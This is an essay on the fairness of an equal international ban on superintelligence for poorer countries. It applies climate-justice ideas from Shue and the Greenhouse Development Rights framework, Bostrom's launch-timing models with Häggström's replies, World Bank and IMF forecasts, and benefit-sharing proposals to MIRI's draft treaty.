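The philosopher Henry Shue argued in *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993) that emissions people need for subsistence should have priority over emissions that serve luxuries, now one of the main ideas of climate justice. He was objecting to the proposal that the world should cut emissions wherever that cost least. It might be cheaper to stop a poor family from growing rice, which releases methane, than to stop a rich family from driving a large car, but the poor family needs the rice to live.

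In a later article, *Subsistence protection and mitigation ambition*, Shue says he devised the distinction to protect people who could afford only fossil fuels, because carbon markets might have priced them out of energy. He adds that clean energy can now be just as affordable. A commentary, *Justifying subsistence emissions, past and present*, examines whether the distinction can still justify shielding the poor from the costs of climate policy. The poor had a claim to energy rather than to carbon as such, and carbon was the only way they could get it.

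The same test is useful for AI. The South Centre, a Geneva-based research organisation of developing countries, lists some plausible subsistence uses in its *Input to the Expert Mechanism on the Right to Development* (2025): tuberculosis screening on mobile phones in India, support for maternal care on remote Pacific islands, and voice-based diagnostic tools in Indigenous languages in Peru. Small models can do this kind of work, often without broadband, and MIRI's draft would leave such applications legal. If poorer countries have a claim to subsistence uses of AI, an equal ban could mostly respect it. Shue's distinction does not support a claim to train large models or to own an AI industry.

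Shue's *Global environment and international inequality* (1999) makes a wider argument from three ordinary principles of fairness. Someone who gained an unfair advantage by imposing burdens on others without their consent should carry extra burdens until equality is restored. In a common effort, those with the most resources should normally contribute the most. And when there is plenty for everyone, nobody should have to live below a decent minimum. Only the first principle depends on what anyone did in the past, but Shue argues that each one implies that rich countries should pay to protect the environment.

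The objection to grandfathering depends on the past, because grandfathering means giving out future shares in proportion to past use. Suppose two countries with equal populations emit 90 and 10 units of carbon and agree to halve the total. Grandfathering gives them 45 and 5, whereas equal shares per person would give them 25 each. The bigger polluter gets nine times the allowance because it polluted more. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 similarly set rich countries' targets as percentages of their 1990 emissions.

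Some philosophers defend a moderate version. Luc Bovens, for example, draws on John Locke to argue that people who put a resource to use when there was plenty for everyone may keep some claim to it, since they built their lives around it. Simon Caney argues in *Just Emissions* that emissions matter only because of what people can do with them, so it is a mistake to look for a fair division of emissions separately from everything else people need. A country with a small carbon allowance and plenty of solar power may have no complaint. For the same reason, a critic of an equal ban shouldn't ask for equal computation. Whether the ban is fair would depend on everything countries have under it, including income, access to AI and a say in the rules.

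### Greenhouse Development Rights

*The Greenhouse Development Rights Framework* (2008), by Paul Baer, Tom Athanasiou, Sivan Kartha and Eric Kemp-Benedict, turns these ideas into a formula. It sets a development threshold of $7,500 a year per person, adjusted for local prices, and people below it have no duty to pay for climate action. A country's capacity is the income its people earn above the threshold. Its responsibility is its emissions since 1990, minus those from consumption below the threshold. Under the framework, each country should pay a share of the global cost equal to the average of its share of world capacity and its share of world responsibility.

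A hypothetical world consists of two countries, C and D, with ten million people each. Everyone in C earns $30,000. In D, eight million people earn $2,500 and two million earn $15,000. To keep the calculation simple, emissions within each country are proportional to income.

| Step | Country C | Country D |
|---|---:|---:|
| Total income | $300 billion | $50 billion |
| Income above the threshold (capacity) | $225 billion | $15 billion |
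| Share of capacity | 93.75% | 6.25% |
| Emissions since 1990, million tonnes | 1,800 | 500 |
| Emissions above the threshold (responsibility) | 1,350 | 150 |
| Share of responsibility | 90% | 10% |
| Share of the bill | 91.9% | 8.1% |

If climate action costs $10 billion, C pays about $9.2 billion and D about $0.8 billion. D's average income of $5,000 is below the threshold, but D still pays because two million of its people can afford to. The framework is designed this way so that rich people in poor countries cannot use their neighbours' poverty to avoid paying.

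When the framework is applied to an AI ban, the half of the calculation based on responsibility no longer applies, because nobody has used superintelligence. C's share then rises from 91.9% to 93.75%. The change is small because the richer country in this example also emitted more. A critic therefore doesn't need to prove that rich countries did anything wrong to argue that they should pay nearly all the costs of a ban. MIRI's draft already moves in this direction for its regular budget.

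The framework determines who pays, though, and does not exempt D from the global limit on carbon. Under the framework, C would help pay for D to develop while burning less coal. The equivalent for AI would be helping countries without frontier AI get better medicine or schooling without large training runs, rather than allowing them to build what the ban forbids.

### Kicking away the ladder

The economist Ha-Joon Chang is more suspicious of rules that rich countries write. His book *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002) takes its title from Friedrich List, a nineteenth-century German economist who accused Britain of climbing to wealth behind tariffs and then recommending free trade to everyone else. By Chang's figures, Britain charged tariffs of 45 to 55% on manufactured imports in 1820, and the United States 40 to 50% in 1875. He argues that rich countries grew rich through policies like these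 and later used the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization to press poorer countries to give up the same policies.

The economic historian Douglas Irwin objected that Chang looked only at countries that succeeded, and that countries that failed to develop may have used the same policies even more heavily. Even if Chang is right that Britain and America used tariffs, tariffs may not be what made them rich.

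Chang's ladder metaphor is misleading when applied to a superintelligence ban, because the leaders would also have to stop climbing. Free trade let Britain keep getting richer, but MIRI's draft would stop American and Chinese companies from training their next frontier models. Chang's charge fits the draft's rules on chip factories much better. Taiwan's government provided about half of the initial capital for the chipmaker TSMC in 1987. Under the draft, a country that wanted to do the same would need American and Chinese permission.

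### Development rights in the debate about AI

People have begun to apply these ideas to AI, but usually not to an equal ban. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), which is about AI governance in general, treats AI as first of all a development issue and objects to a handful of large economies deciding how to govern it. The South Centre calls for help with technology without intellectual property barriers or restrictive end-use requirements, meaning conditions on what the recipient does with the technology. This demand would clash with a ban, since the treaty's inspectors would have to check what members did with their chips. The South Centre is not against prohibitions, however, and wants governments to strictly regulate or ban AI systems used in sensitive public decisions if those systems cannot guarantee compliance with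 human rights law.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) warns that the concentration of computing power, investment and decision-making may undermine the right to share in scientific progress. It discusses the present market, where no ban is in force, and its proposed remedies include shared public infrastructure and easier access to patents.

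*Why Tech Leaders Warn About Superintelligence but Can’t Slow the Race*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, includes a warning about a "two-tier world." Pavan Kushwaha, who runs the cybersecurity company Kratikal, fears that only advanced nations will have the knowledge and regulatory power to develop or govern AI safely if other countries are not included from the start. Rajesh Chhabra of the software company Acronis also wants emerging countries included from the outset, in a safety framework comparable to nuclear governance, although nuclear governance is itself tiered. Both worry about something close to a tiered treaty. Their complaint would not apply to the central promise of an equal ban, although it might apply to the body that enforced the ban.

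Concern for poorer countries does not always lead to this view. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* argues that developers have no foolproof way to keep the most advanced models in line with human values, and that this could lead to catastrophe, possibly even human extinction. It urges people who care about these countries to use whatever influence they have over how such AI develops.

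### The argument against an equal ban

Put together, the case against an equal ban runs roughly as follows.

1. A rule that limits a valuable technology for everyone is unfair if some states keep what they gained by using it freely, while others lose the same chance and get nothing for it.
2. A few states gained large advantages by freely using the technology that an equal ban would limit.
3. The ban would take the same chance away from the others.
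4. It would give them nothing for it.
5. An equal ban is therefore unfair.

The obvious objection to the second premise is that no state has used superintelligence, so there is no past use to repay and no share to grandfather. The rule would be like a ban on a fuel that nobody has ever burned. If the treaty contained only a promise not to build superintelligence, I think most readers would have to accept that this objection defeats the argument.

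The critic's best reply is that any workable treaty would have to ban more than superintelligence itself. *Article I* (If Anyone Builds It), from the online version of MIRI's draft, also covers activities that advance toward superintelligence. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) proposes banning large training runs and restricting research. The leading countries have already used these activities to build their industries. If "the technology" means large training runs, advanced chips and research on training methods, the second premise is true.

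The third premise then holds for more countries than one might expect. DeepSeek estimated that renting the chips for the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 would cost about $5.6 million. That run used roughly three times the computation MIRI's draft would allow, so a run at the limit would cost around $2 million at the same prices. This excludes salaries, earlier research and failed attempts, but the governments of Nigeria or Vietnam could afford that amount. Even a modest national model might need approval under MIRI's draft. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per numerical weight for each fragment of text, so a model with 8 billion weights trained on a trillion fragments takes about 5 × 10^22 operations (FLOP), which is above the draft's threshold for approval.

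The comparison with carbon is only partly right. The atmosphere can absorb a limited amount of carbon, so every tonne one country emits leaves less room for the others. A training run in California doesn't use up a shared allowance in this way. MIRI's ceiling also applies to each run separately, so there is no world total to divide. Strict grandfathering would occur mainly where the draft lets existing models keep running, or where it caps world chip output and leaves production with the countries that already have factories.

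The objection about past use doesn't rule out a different kind of responsibility, which is responsibility for creating the danger. If a ban is necessary, that is largely because companies in a few countries brought AI close to a dangerous point. A university in Nairobi would lose the freedom to work on cheaper training because of a danger that laboratories in California and China did much more to create. This resembles Shue's first principle, which concerns a party that imposes burdens on others without their consent. The leading countries could reply that their research also gave the world useful models, and that scientists in many countries contributed to it. Both points reduce their responsibility but don't obviously eliminate it.

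None of this would entitle a poorer country to an exemption. Suppose a few families in a village have wells, and the village learns that digging one more could poison everybody's water. Letting the other families dig wells would be a terrible way to make up for the unfairness, but the families with wells could share their water. The first premise is most plausible as a demand for something in return, not for an equal chance to do the dangerous thing. The argument then depends mainly on the fourth premise, which negotiators could make false by changing the rest of the treaty without changing the ban.

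## The view that a ban costs poor people most by delaying benefits

Someone who cares mainly about poor people might oppose an equal ban even if it came with generous compensation. People in poorer countries die younger than people in rich ones, and a superintelligence might find cures for much of what kills them. Every year of a ban would then be a year without those cures. Like most of the ban's defenders, someone with this view compares the ban with a future without one, but they reach the opposite conclusion. Much of the material for this view comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who also co-wrote the argument about the girl in Azerbaijan.

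### Superintelligence as risky surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building a superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, so people alive now are not safe even if nobody builds one. Other writers' comparison to Russian roulette leaves this out, because someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe.

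Bostrom takes a person-affecting stance, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal stance would also count everyone who might be born later, but he leaves that analysis for future work. The choice matters a great deal because extinction would kill everyone alive and also prevent every later generation from being born.

His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. Let *P* be the chance that the launch kills everyone, *L*_now the average number of years people have left without superintelligence, and *L*_after the number they would have if the launch went well. Launching raises life expectancy if

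(1 − *P*) × *L*_after > *L*_now.

Bostrom sets *L*_now at 40 years, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). For *L*_after, he supposes that new medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. With these numbers, launching raises life expectancy if *P* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

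This result depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. Bostrom also considers an *L*_after of only 60 years, which might apply if superintelligence did not treat ageing itself. The highest tolerable risk then falls to 33%, or 67% if life after the launch were also twice as good. Even 33% is well above 5%, a common median forecast among experts, so a person who accepted the framework and that forecast would still want to launch.

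Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, estimates that delaying major medical discoveries by a decade could contribute to the premature deaths of around a billion people alive today. That looks too high. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people die in ten years, and even a superintelligence could not prevent all of those deaths. The total would be closer to a billion if the ten-year delay came later in the century, when there will be more old people. But even a tenth of Barnett's figure would be a terrible loss, and most of the dead would be in poorer countries, because most people live there.

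### How long a ban could last before it cost more than it saved

Existing proposals allow for the ban to end, so the choice between now and never doesn't fit them very well. Bostrom's second model fits better. In it, one person in 40 dies each year while the world waits, and safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year. Life expectancy is the years people live during the wait, plus 1,400 years multiplied by both the chance of surviving the wait and the chance that the launch goes well.

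Delaying the launch is worthwhile as long as another year lowers the risk by more than the share of people who would die that year and miss a successful launch. Suppose safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. By Bostrom's formula, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. Waiting another year would then lower the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2% of people would die in that year and miss a successful launch.

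The table applies this formula to a 30-year ban, which is not one of Bostrom's own cases. It gives remaining life expectancy in years and assumes the same 10% yearly progress on safety.

| Risk if launched today | Launch today | Launch at the best time | Launch after a 30-year ban |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 1,330 | 1,330 (no delay) | 680 |
| 20% | 1,120 | 1,120 (8 months) | 680 |
| 50% | 700 | 910 (9 years) | 670 |
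| 80% | 280 | 820 (14 years) | 660 |

The last column hardly changes because 30 years of research would make the launch fairly safe in every row. The loss comes from the wait, during which 53% of the people alive today would die. Compared with launching today, the ban lengthens average life only if today's risk is above about 52%. MIRI thinks the risk is far higher and most surveyed researchers think it is far lower, so on this model they should disagree about a long ban even if they agree about everything else. Still, a launch after 30 years is far better for people alive today than no launch, which would leave them with an average of 40 more years of life.

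Short delays are mostly best in Bostrom's more elaborate models too. He expects safety research to go fastest once a system is ready, because researchers can then test it. He would therefore develop the system quickly, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Under MIRI's draft, development would stop much earlier. If MIRI is right that people could lose control of such a system while testing it, Bostrom's pause may come too late to be safe.

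Medical progress during the ban would also change the calculation. Bostrom imagines a treatment, found without superintelligence, that slows age-related decline by 90% within five years. Fewer people would then die during a 50-year wait for a safe launch than during a ten-year wait at today's death rates. MIRI's draft keeps AI for drug discovery legal, so such a breakthrough is possible under the ban, although progress against ageing has been slow so far.

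### Why the worst-off should want an earlier launch

The analysis so far treats the world's population as one average person. In a section on distribution, Bostrom points out that the best launch date differs between people. An old or sick person may die during a delay that a healthy 20-year-old would easily survive. Someone who is poor or miserable has less to lose if the launch goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well. So out of self-interest, the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier date than people who are comfortable.

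The difference in acceptable risk can be large when the medical gains are modest. Suppose a successful launch adds 20 years to everyone's life. A person with 8 years left would then have 28 and could accept a risk of up to 71% (1 − 8/28). A person with 55 years left would have 75 and could accept only 27%. If everyone could instead expect 1,400 years, both could accept risks above 95%.

Prioritarians, who include many moral philosophers and some economists, give a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is. The worst-off have reason to want an earlier launch of superintelligence, so giving extra weight to their benefits shortens the best delay for the world as a whole.

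Bostrom argues that people in poorer countries have less time, on average, to wait for the benefits of superintelligence, even though their populations are younger. Life expectancy at birth in the richest countries can exceed that in the poorest by more than 25 years. Age narrows this gap, since a 19-year-old in Niger can wait longer than a 60-year-old in Italy. The gap is therefore considerably smaller when one compares the average years that living people have left, but it does not close.

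One version of prioritarianism supports the opposite conclusion. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living far beyond 70 adds little. The worst-off are then the young, who might never reach 70, and a risky launch is a bad bet for them. This view should appeal to anyone whose main worry about poorer countries is that so many people there die as children or young adults. Bostrom rejects it. He thinks extra years seem less valuable in old age only because old people are now often ill and lonely. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

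### Whether poor people would get the cure

Bostrom says that citizens of the leading country might gain more than others, but he leaves the question of who benefits outside the paper's scope. That is a very large omission for a claim about poor people. In his model, everybody gets the 1,400 years if the launch succeeds.

One can extend his formula to cover access. The extension is not in his paper, and the values in it are invented. Let *a* be the chance that a given poor person gets the new medicine after a successful launch. If they don't get it, they live as long as they would have anyway. The highest risk that person could accept is then

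1 − *L*_now / (*a* × *L*_after + (1 − *a*) × *L*_now).

| Chance of access (*a*) | Tolerable risk if *L*_after is 1,400 years | Tolerable risk if *L*_after is 60 years |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 97% | 33% |
| 50% | 94% | 20% |
| 10% | 77% | 5% |
| 5% | 63% | 2% |
| 1% | 25% | 0.5% |

If medicine could give people 1,400 years, launching superintelligence could be worth the risk even for someone unlikely to get the treatment. A 1% chance of 1,400 years is worth 14 years on average, which is a lot to someone with 40 years left. With the modest gain, the case for launching fails quickly as access gets worse. With a 10% chance of access, that person could accept at most about a 5% risk of extinction.

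The first column of results also assumes that a small chance of a very long life is worth as much as a certain gain of a few years, though most people would not value them equally. Bostrom accounts for this in his later models by counting each extra year somewhat less than the one before, using a rate from health economics. Applying that rate to the totals here reduces the 25% in the bottom row to about 11%.

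The claim that poor people have the most reason to hurry also depends on access. Suppose a person in a rich country has 45 years left and is certain to get the medicine, while a person in a poor country has 35 years left. If the medicine offers 1,400 years of life, the poorer person can accept the greater risk only if their chance of access is above about 77%. Below that, judged by length of life alone, the richer person has the stronger reason to launch superintelligence. A ban would then take more expected years from the rich than from the poor, contrary to this view.

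Nobody knows what *a* would be. The history of HIV treatment is partly encouraging. Effective drug combinations became available in rich countries in 1996, but in 2003 only about 2% of the people in sub-Saharan Africa who needed them were getting them. By 2008, 44% were. If new medicine spread like that, many people would die waiting for it, but most of the young would eventually benefit. Tuberculosis is less encouraging, because it still kills more than a million people a year even though cheap drugs cure it. A superintelligence might make medicine far cheaper to produce, or its owners might not need poor countries as customers. Governments could also agree in advance to share the benefits, which would raise *a*.

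The formula also favours launching because it treats people who miss out on the medicine as otherwise no worse off. If superintelligence made their labour worthless or left their country powerless against another state, they could end up worse off even if the launch went well for everyone else.

### Consent and future people

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's conclusion reckless. He thinks it strange that Bostrom now leaves out people in the far future, because Bostrom's earlier work helped found longtermism, the view that their welfare matters enormously. In 2003, Bostrom argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. Häggström suspects that considering only living people is a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish an argument for haste without having to defend it.

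Bostrom says that the analysis implies no particular policy. He writes that nobody controls the date of superintelligence and that attempts to change it could backfire in ways his models leave out. He worries that an international ban could become permanent or require something close to a global police state, and that a weakly enforced one would leave development to the least cooperative governments. He also worries that the people who decide when to launch will mostly be neither very old nor very sick, and so will always have a reason to wait a little longer. Someone arguing on behalf of poor people could add that these decision-makers won't be poor either.

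Häggström's second objection is that living people want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. They also care about their children, and many care about what happens to humanity. He thinks most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom argues that concern for relatives roughly cancels out: grandparents want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, who want an earlier one for the sake of their grandparents. But this covers only relatives who are already alive, and leaves out, for example, a Kenyan mother's hope of having great-grandchildren.

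The simple test has another problem if one reads *P* as the share of people who die, as Bostrom allows in a footnote. A launch certain to kill 96% of humanity and give the rest 1,400 years would pass, since 4% of 1,400 is 56. Hardly anyone would call that acceptable. One can answer that killing people for others' benefit is worse than letting a risky technology go ahead, and that a shared risk at least treats people equally. But people with poor access to the technology would share the risk without sharing the benefit.

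Häggström himself thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds a superintelligence. He does not require everyone to consent, which he concedes would amount to a blanket prohibition. Roughly two-thirds of the world's population lives in poorer countries, so requiring majority consent would give people there far more influence than they have now. It would also address the argument from imposed risk more directly than compensation does. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent.

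Supporters of a launch can ask the same question about the ban. A woman in Malawi with an incurable cancer has not agreed to wait 30 years either. The launch might kill her, whereas the ban only leaves her without a treatment that doesn't exist yet, and most people think killing is worse than failing to rescue. But someone who counts only outcomes will think the difference is small. A global vote could in principle go either way. If the people with the most to gain knew the risks and voted to launch, Häggström's test would give him no grounds to object on their behalf.

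### What existing AI could do for poorer countries

Bostrom's argument is about medicine that only a superintelligence could produce. People who say a ban would hurt poor countries often mean the loss of more ordinary benefits, such as tutoring, farming advice or help for small businesses. International bodies have studied these uses and don't think poorer countries need frontier models to benefit from them.

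The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) recommends that developing countries first adopt existing AI tools and adapt them to local conditions, and only later, if ever, build frontier systems. The Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, says in the press release *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) that such countries "do not need large models or big data centers". In Ghana, an AI mathematics tutor called Rori works by text message on basic phones. Pupils who used it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months gained nearly a full year of learning, at about $5 each. In the Indian state of Telangana, AI weather forecasts led some farmers to spend more on their crops and saved others as much as $560. The Bank estimates that AI could make workers more productive in 16.2% of jobs in developing countries (including China), not far below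 the 18.7% in rich ones.

Those cases are promising, but the evidence for most others is thin. The World Bank found that only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measured its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. One tool used in Nigeria ordered far too many laboratory tests, because its training data came from rich countries.

Forecasts for whole economies are fairly modest. In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario, AI raises the growth that developing economies can sustain from 4.1% to 4.9% a year during the 2020s, and that of advanced economies from 1.2% to 3.6%. An extra 0.8 points a year would leave a developing country about 8% richer after ten years. The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) warns that estimates of extra productivity growth in the United States alone range from 0.07 to about 1 percentage point a year, and that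 the few studies of developing economies generally predict much smaller gains. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), a study for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), estimates that AI could boost growth more than twice as much in advanced economies as in low-income countries.

Another IMF team, Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues (2026), gives the most detailed figures for Africa in *Unlocking the Potential*. They estimate that AI would raise productivity in sub-Saharan Africa by only 0.2% over ten years under current conditions. With fast and wide adoption, the gain could be 2.1%, and national income could end up about 4% higher. For each sector, they multiply three things: the share of tasks that AI can affect, the share of workers or firms that use it, and the saving on each task. For example, if AI can affect 20% of tasks, 10% of firms use it and it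 saves 10% of the cost of each task, productivity rises by 0.2% (0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1). If three times as many firms used the same AI, the gain would be 0.6%.

A ban on new frontier models would not directly stop those extra firms from using AI. The main obstacles are unreliable electricity and internet access, and a treaty on superintelligence would not make either harder to fix. Schindler and colleagues report that about half of the region's people lack reliable electricity, and that 78% of firms have routine power cuts, which cost them 8.4% of their sales on average. According to the World Bank, more than two-thirds of the region's rural schools have no dependable internet connection.

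Most of the adaptation that the Bank recommends would also stay legal under MIRI's draft. By the usual rule of thumb, fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of local-language text takes about 5 × 10^19 FLOP, which is half a percent of what the draft lets anyone use without permission. Text-message tutors and crop advice could continue much as before and reach many more people.

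A ban would still put some of the expected gains at risk. Schindler and colleagues' high estimate assumes that AI spreads into more sectors, and its spread into farming and other manual work may depend on AI becoming more capable than it is now. Advanced models have become much cheaper to use, but the draft's limits on chip production and on research into cheaper training could slow or reverse that trend. If governments also had to restrict inference, poorer countries could lose tools they already use.

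None of these forecasts measures what countries would lose under a ban on superintelligence, because they treat AI as a technology like electricity or the internet. Schindler and colleagues deliberately leave out scientific discoveries made by AI, from which Bostrom expects nearly all the benefit. A government that expects only the kind of gains the World Bank describes would give up fairly little by accepting a ban, provided that the treaty protected its access to existing models. If it expects the gains Bostrom describes, it would give up a great deal, but only if its own citizens would have received the medicine.

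## The view that a ban is fair only with benefit-sharing

Many people who worry about poorer countries would accept an equal ban if it came with benefit-sharing, meaning deliberate efforts to give other countries access to AI resources, AI systems or the money AI earns. Some see sharing as compensation for what the ban takes away, and some see it as a way to get hesitant governments to sign. Others think rich countries would have a duty to share even without a ban. People often treat these as one argument because all three have rich countries giving something to poor ones. But the recipients would differ depending on the argument, and only the compensation argument implies that a ban without sharing is itself unfair.

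### Compensation, inducement and duty

On this view, those whom the ban makes worse off should be compensated according to how much they lose. The largest payments would then go to American AI companies and their investors. Malawi would lose almost nothing, so Malawians might end up paying Nvidia's shareholders. That would be absurd, so the principle needs a restriction. The most natural one is that people who helped create a danger should not be paid to stop. Bystanders would still be compensated, such as a university in Nairobi that is no longer allowed to study cheaper training methods. Even then, most of the compensation would go to countries like Brazil, Vietnam or Germany, which have more AI research and industry to lose than the poorest countries do.

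A defender of the ban can reply that it also protects these countries from extinction, which is worth more than any research programme. Whether that protection counts as compensation depends on whether anyone is responsible for the danger. Suppose a factory will stop poisoning a river only if the villagers downstream give up fishing. The villagers gain overall, but they already had a right to clean water, so they can still ask to be paid for the fish. If superintelligence is like the factory, protection from it doesn't count as compensation either. If it is more like an asteroid, for which nobody is responsible, protection does count and there may be nothing left to compensate.

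The coalition behind the ban doesn't owe anyone an inducement to join. It pays whatever persuades a government to join, and it pays most to governments whose absence would do the most damage. Suppose staying out is worth $3 billion a year to some country and joining is worth $2 billion. The coalition then has to offer at least $1 billion a year. But if it refuses to sell chips to non-members and blocks their AI exports, staying out might be worth only $1.5 billion, and the coalition wouldn't need to pay anything. A coalition that cares only about membership will use threats or payments, whichever is cheaper. On this reasoning, a ban without benefit-sharing might attract fewer members, but that wouldn't make it unfair.

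If sharing is a duty, need determines the amount, and the poorest people have the strongest claim. The duty could rest on the development rights discussed earlier, or simply on the fact that some people are very poor and others could easily help them. The failure to share would then be an injustice that existed before the ban, so it would not make the ban itself unfair, just as unjust taxes don't make a country's speed limit unfair. The exception would be a ban that made the duty harder to fulfil, for instance by shrinking the income that rich countries would have shared.

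*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, is the fullest study of the practical options. It identifies three motives behind existing calls for sharing. The first is economic growth in poorer countries, and the second is technological self-determination, a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values and needs. Both fit the idea of a duty to share. The third is geopolitical and mostly about inducement. A leading state might offer access to AI in return for safety commitments or diplomatic support. The report doesn't list compensation for a ban because it is about a world in which AI keeps advancing. Many of its options assume that there will be more and more to share.

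### What there would be to share

A ban on superintelligence would mean giving up its profits and any medicine it might have invented. The world would still have its existing models, the chips that run them, people who know how to use them, and any money the models earn. Dennis and colleagues sort the benefits that could be shared into development resources, access to AI systems, and financial proceeds. MIRI's limits would affect each differently.

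Development resources include chips, data, technical skills and knowledge of how to train models. Under MIRI's draft, members could still supply one another with chips, but they would have to give 14 days' notice of each transfer, and any large cluster might have to be within 12 hours of an international airport so that inspectors could reach it. Open datasets would remain useful, including those in neglected languages, such as the ones gathered by the AI company Cohere's Aya project. The two documents conflict over research on training methods. Dennis and colleagues consider methods that need less data especially promising because they would help newcomers without hurting the leading companies, but Scher and colleagues list better data efficiency among the advances that could undermine the treaty.

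The ban would reduce access to existing systems least. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, both downloadable models from 2025, each took several times more computation to train than the draft would allow for a new model. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using such models, and they would permit modest further training. A university in Nairobi could therefore adapt a much better model than it could legally train from scratch.

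Companies could also charge less in poorer countries. Dennis and colleagues note that a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere in January 2025, at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Netflix and Microsoft already vary their prices by country, and governments could subsidise AI access much as donors subsidise vaccines. Dennis and colleagues also suggest research to make models cheaper to run, but the draft's restrictions on algorithms and more efficient chips would cover some of that research.

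Money is the most flexible thing to share, since recipients could spend it on roads or malaria nets, but a ban would leave less of it to share. Under the Windfall Clause, a 2019 proposal, AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of their profits above a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of world output. If a ban halted development, they would probably never reach that threshold. Ordinary AI profits would provide little per person. If they came to $100 billion a year and governments collected 5% for sharing, that would be about a dollar for each person in poorer countries, or about $7 each if it went only to the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty.

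Dennis and colleagues also discuss a public fund that would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. The fund would normally act as insurance, because it would pay most when AI was transforming the economy. Under a ban, however, it would give recipients a financial reason to want development to resume, because its shares would probably fall in value when governments signed the treaty and rise if they lifted the ban. A fixed contribution from general taxation would avoid this incentive.

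Members could still build some new systems. Under the medical exception in MIRI's draft, for example, they could jointly train a model for diagnosing tropical diseases and give it to everyone. Some proposals reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) go further. One would create a joint international laboratory with the sole right to train models using between 10^23 and 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and would ban all training above that range. Such a laboratory would give the treaty's members new models to share, but those models would also be closer to the systems that the ban is supposed to prevent.

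### The Oxford mechanisms and MIRI's offer

In December 2025, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues at Oxford and elsewhere published *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, which defines benefit-sharing as fair distribution of AI's gains and opportunities, and access to them, "under conditions of safety". The framework combines redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer and training with a commitment to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. It isn't about a ban, but it would be easier to combine with one than most frameworks because it treats non-proliferation as part of benefit-sharing.

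The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed several mechanisms that month in its recommendations for India's AI summit of February 2026. The most ambitious is a public AI infrastructure, inspired by the digital payment system that India built as a public service. An Indian supercomputing centre could be its first hub, providing computing credits, running multilingual models and training officials and developers from partner countries. Another proposal is modelled on an approach used in medicine, where patent holders have pooled their patents or charged poorer countries less for licences. Researchers from the countries concerned would also lead a review of how AI helps and harms people after release. The Initiative wants countries to form coalitions around shared needs, such as computing power or a reliable electricity grid, instead of dividing into North and South.

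Most of this could continue under MIRI's limits. Running existing models at a hub and helping people adapt them is roughly the kind of use the draft permits. Patent pools would help with techniques that the treaty's technical body approved, but couldn't include prohibited research.

MIRI's offer is less detailed. In a post about countries that stay outside the treaty, MIRI suggests giving members access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial applications. Wealthier members would give lower-income ones technical assistance and share the costs. MIRI expects monitoring to be expensive for small economies, and expects the United States, China and other early members to pay for much of the groundwork. It also recommends banning imports of AI services from non-members and denying them chips. The offer is plainly an inducement to join, and none of it depends on what a country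 lost or how poor its people are.

The draft treaty contains even less about benefit-sharing. Its preamble includes the phrase "seeking to preserve access to the benefits" of AI, but none of its fifteen articles requires anyone to share them. A later appendix describes a hypothetical path towards the treaty, and in one step countries pool resources so that they don't each need an AI programme. A government that signed the draft to get shared computing would be relying on goodwill.

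### Five objections to sharing

Dennis and colleagues discuss five problems with every form of benefit-sharing, one of which is that it may be redundant. Software spreads easily, people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models, and prices have fallen quickly. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, likewise distinguish diffusion through markets from deliberate sharing. But access isn't cheap for everyone. In early 2025, moderate use of a leading model through its developer's programming interface cost about $18 a month, or 17% of average monthly income in Ethiopia. A ban could also slow the fall in prices, and hospitals in Addis Ababa might have to bid against banks in New York for the same computing time. On the other hand, nobody would need to keep up with an advancing frontier, and old models might become nearly free. Sharing would probably matter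 more for the computing power to run good models at scale than for access to basic ones.

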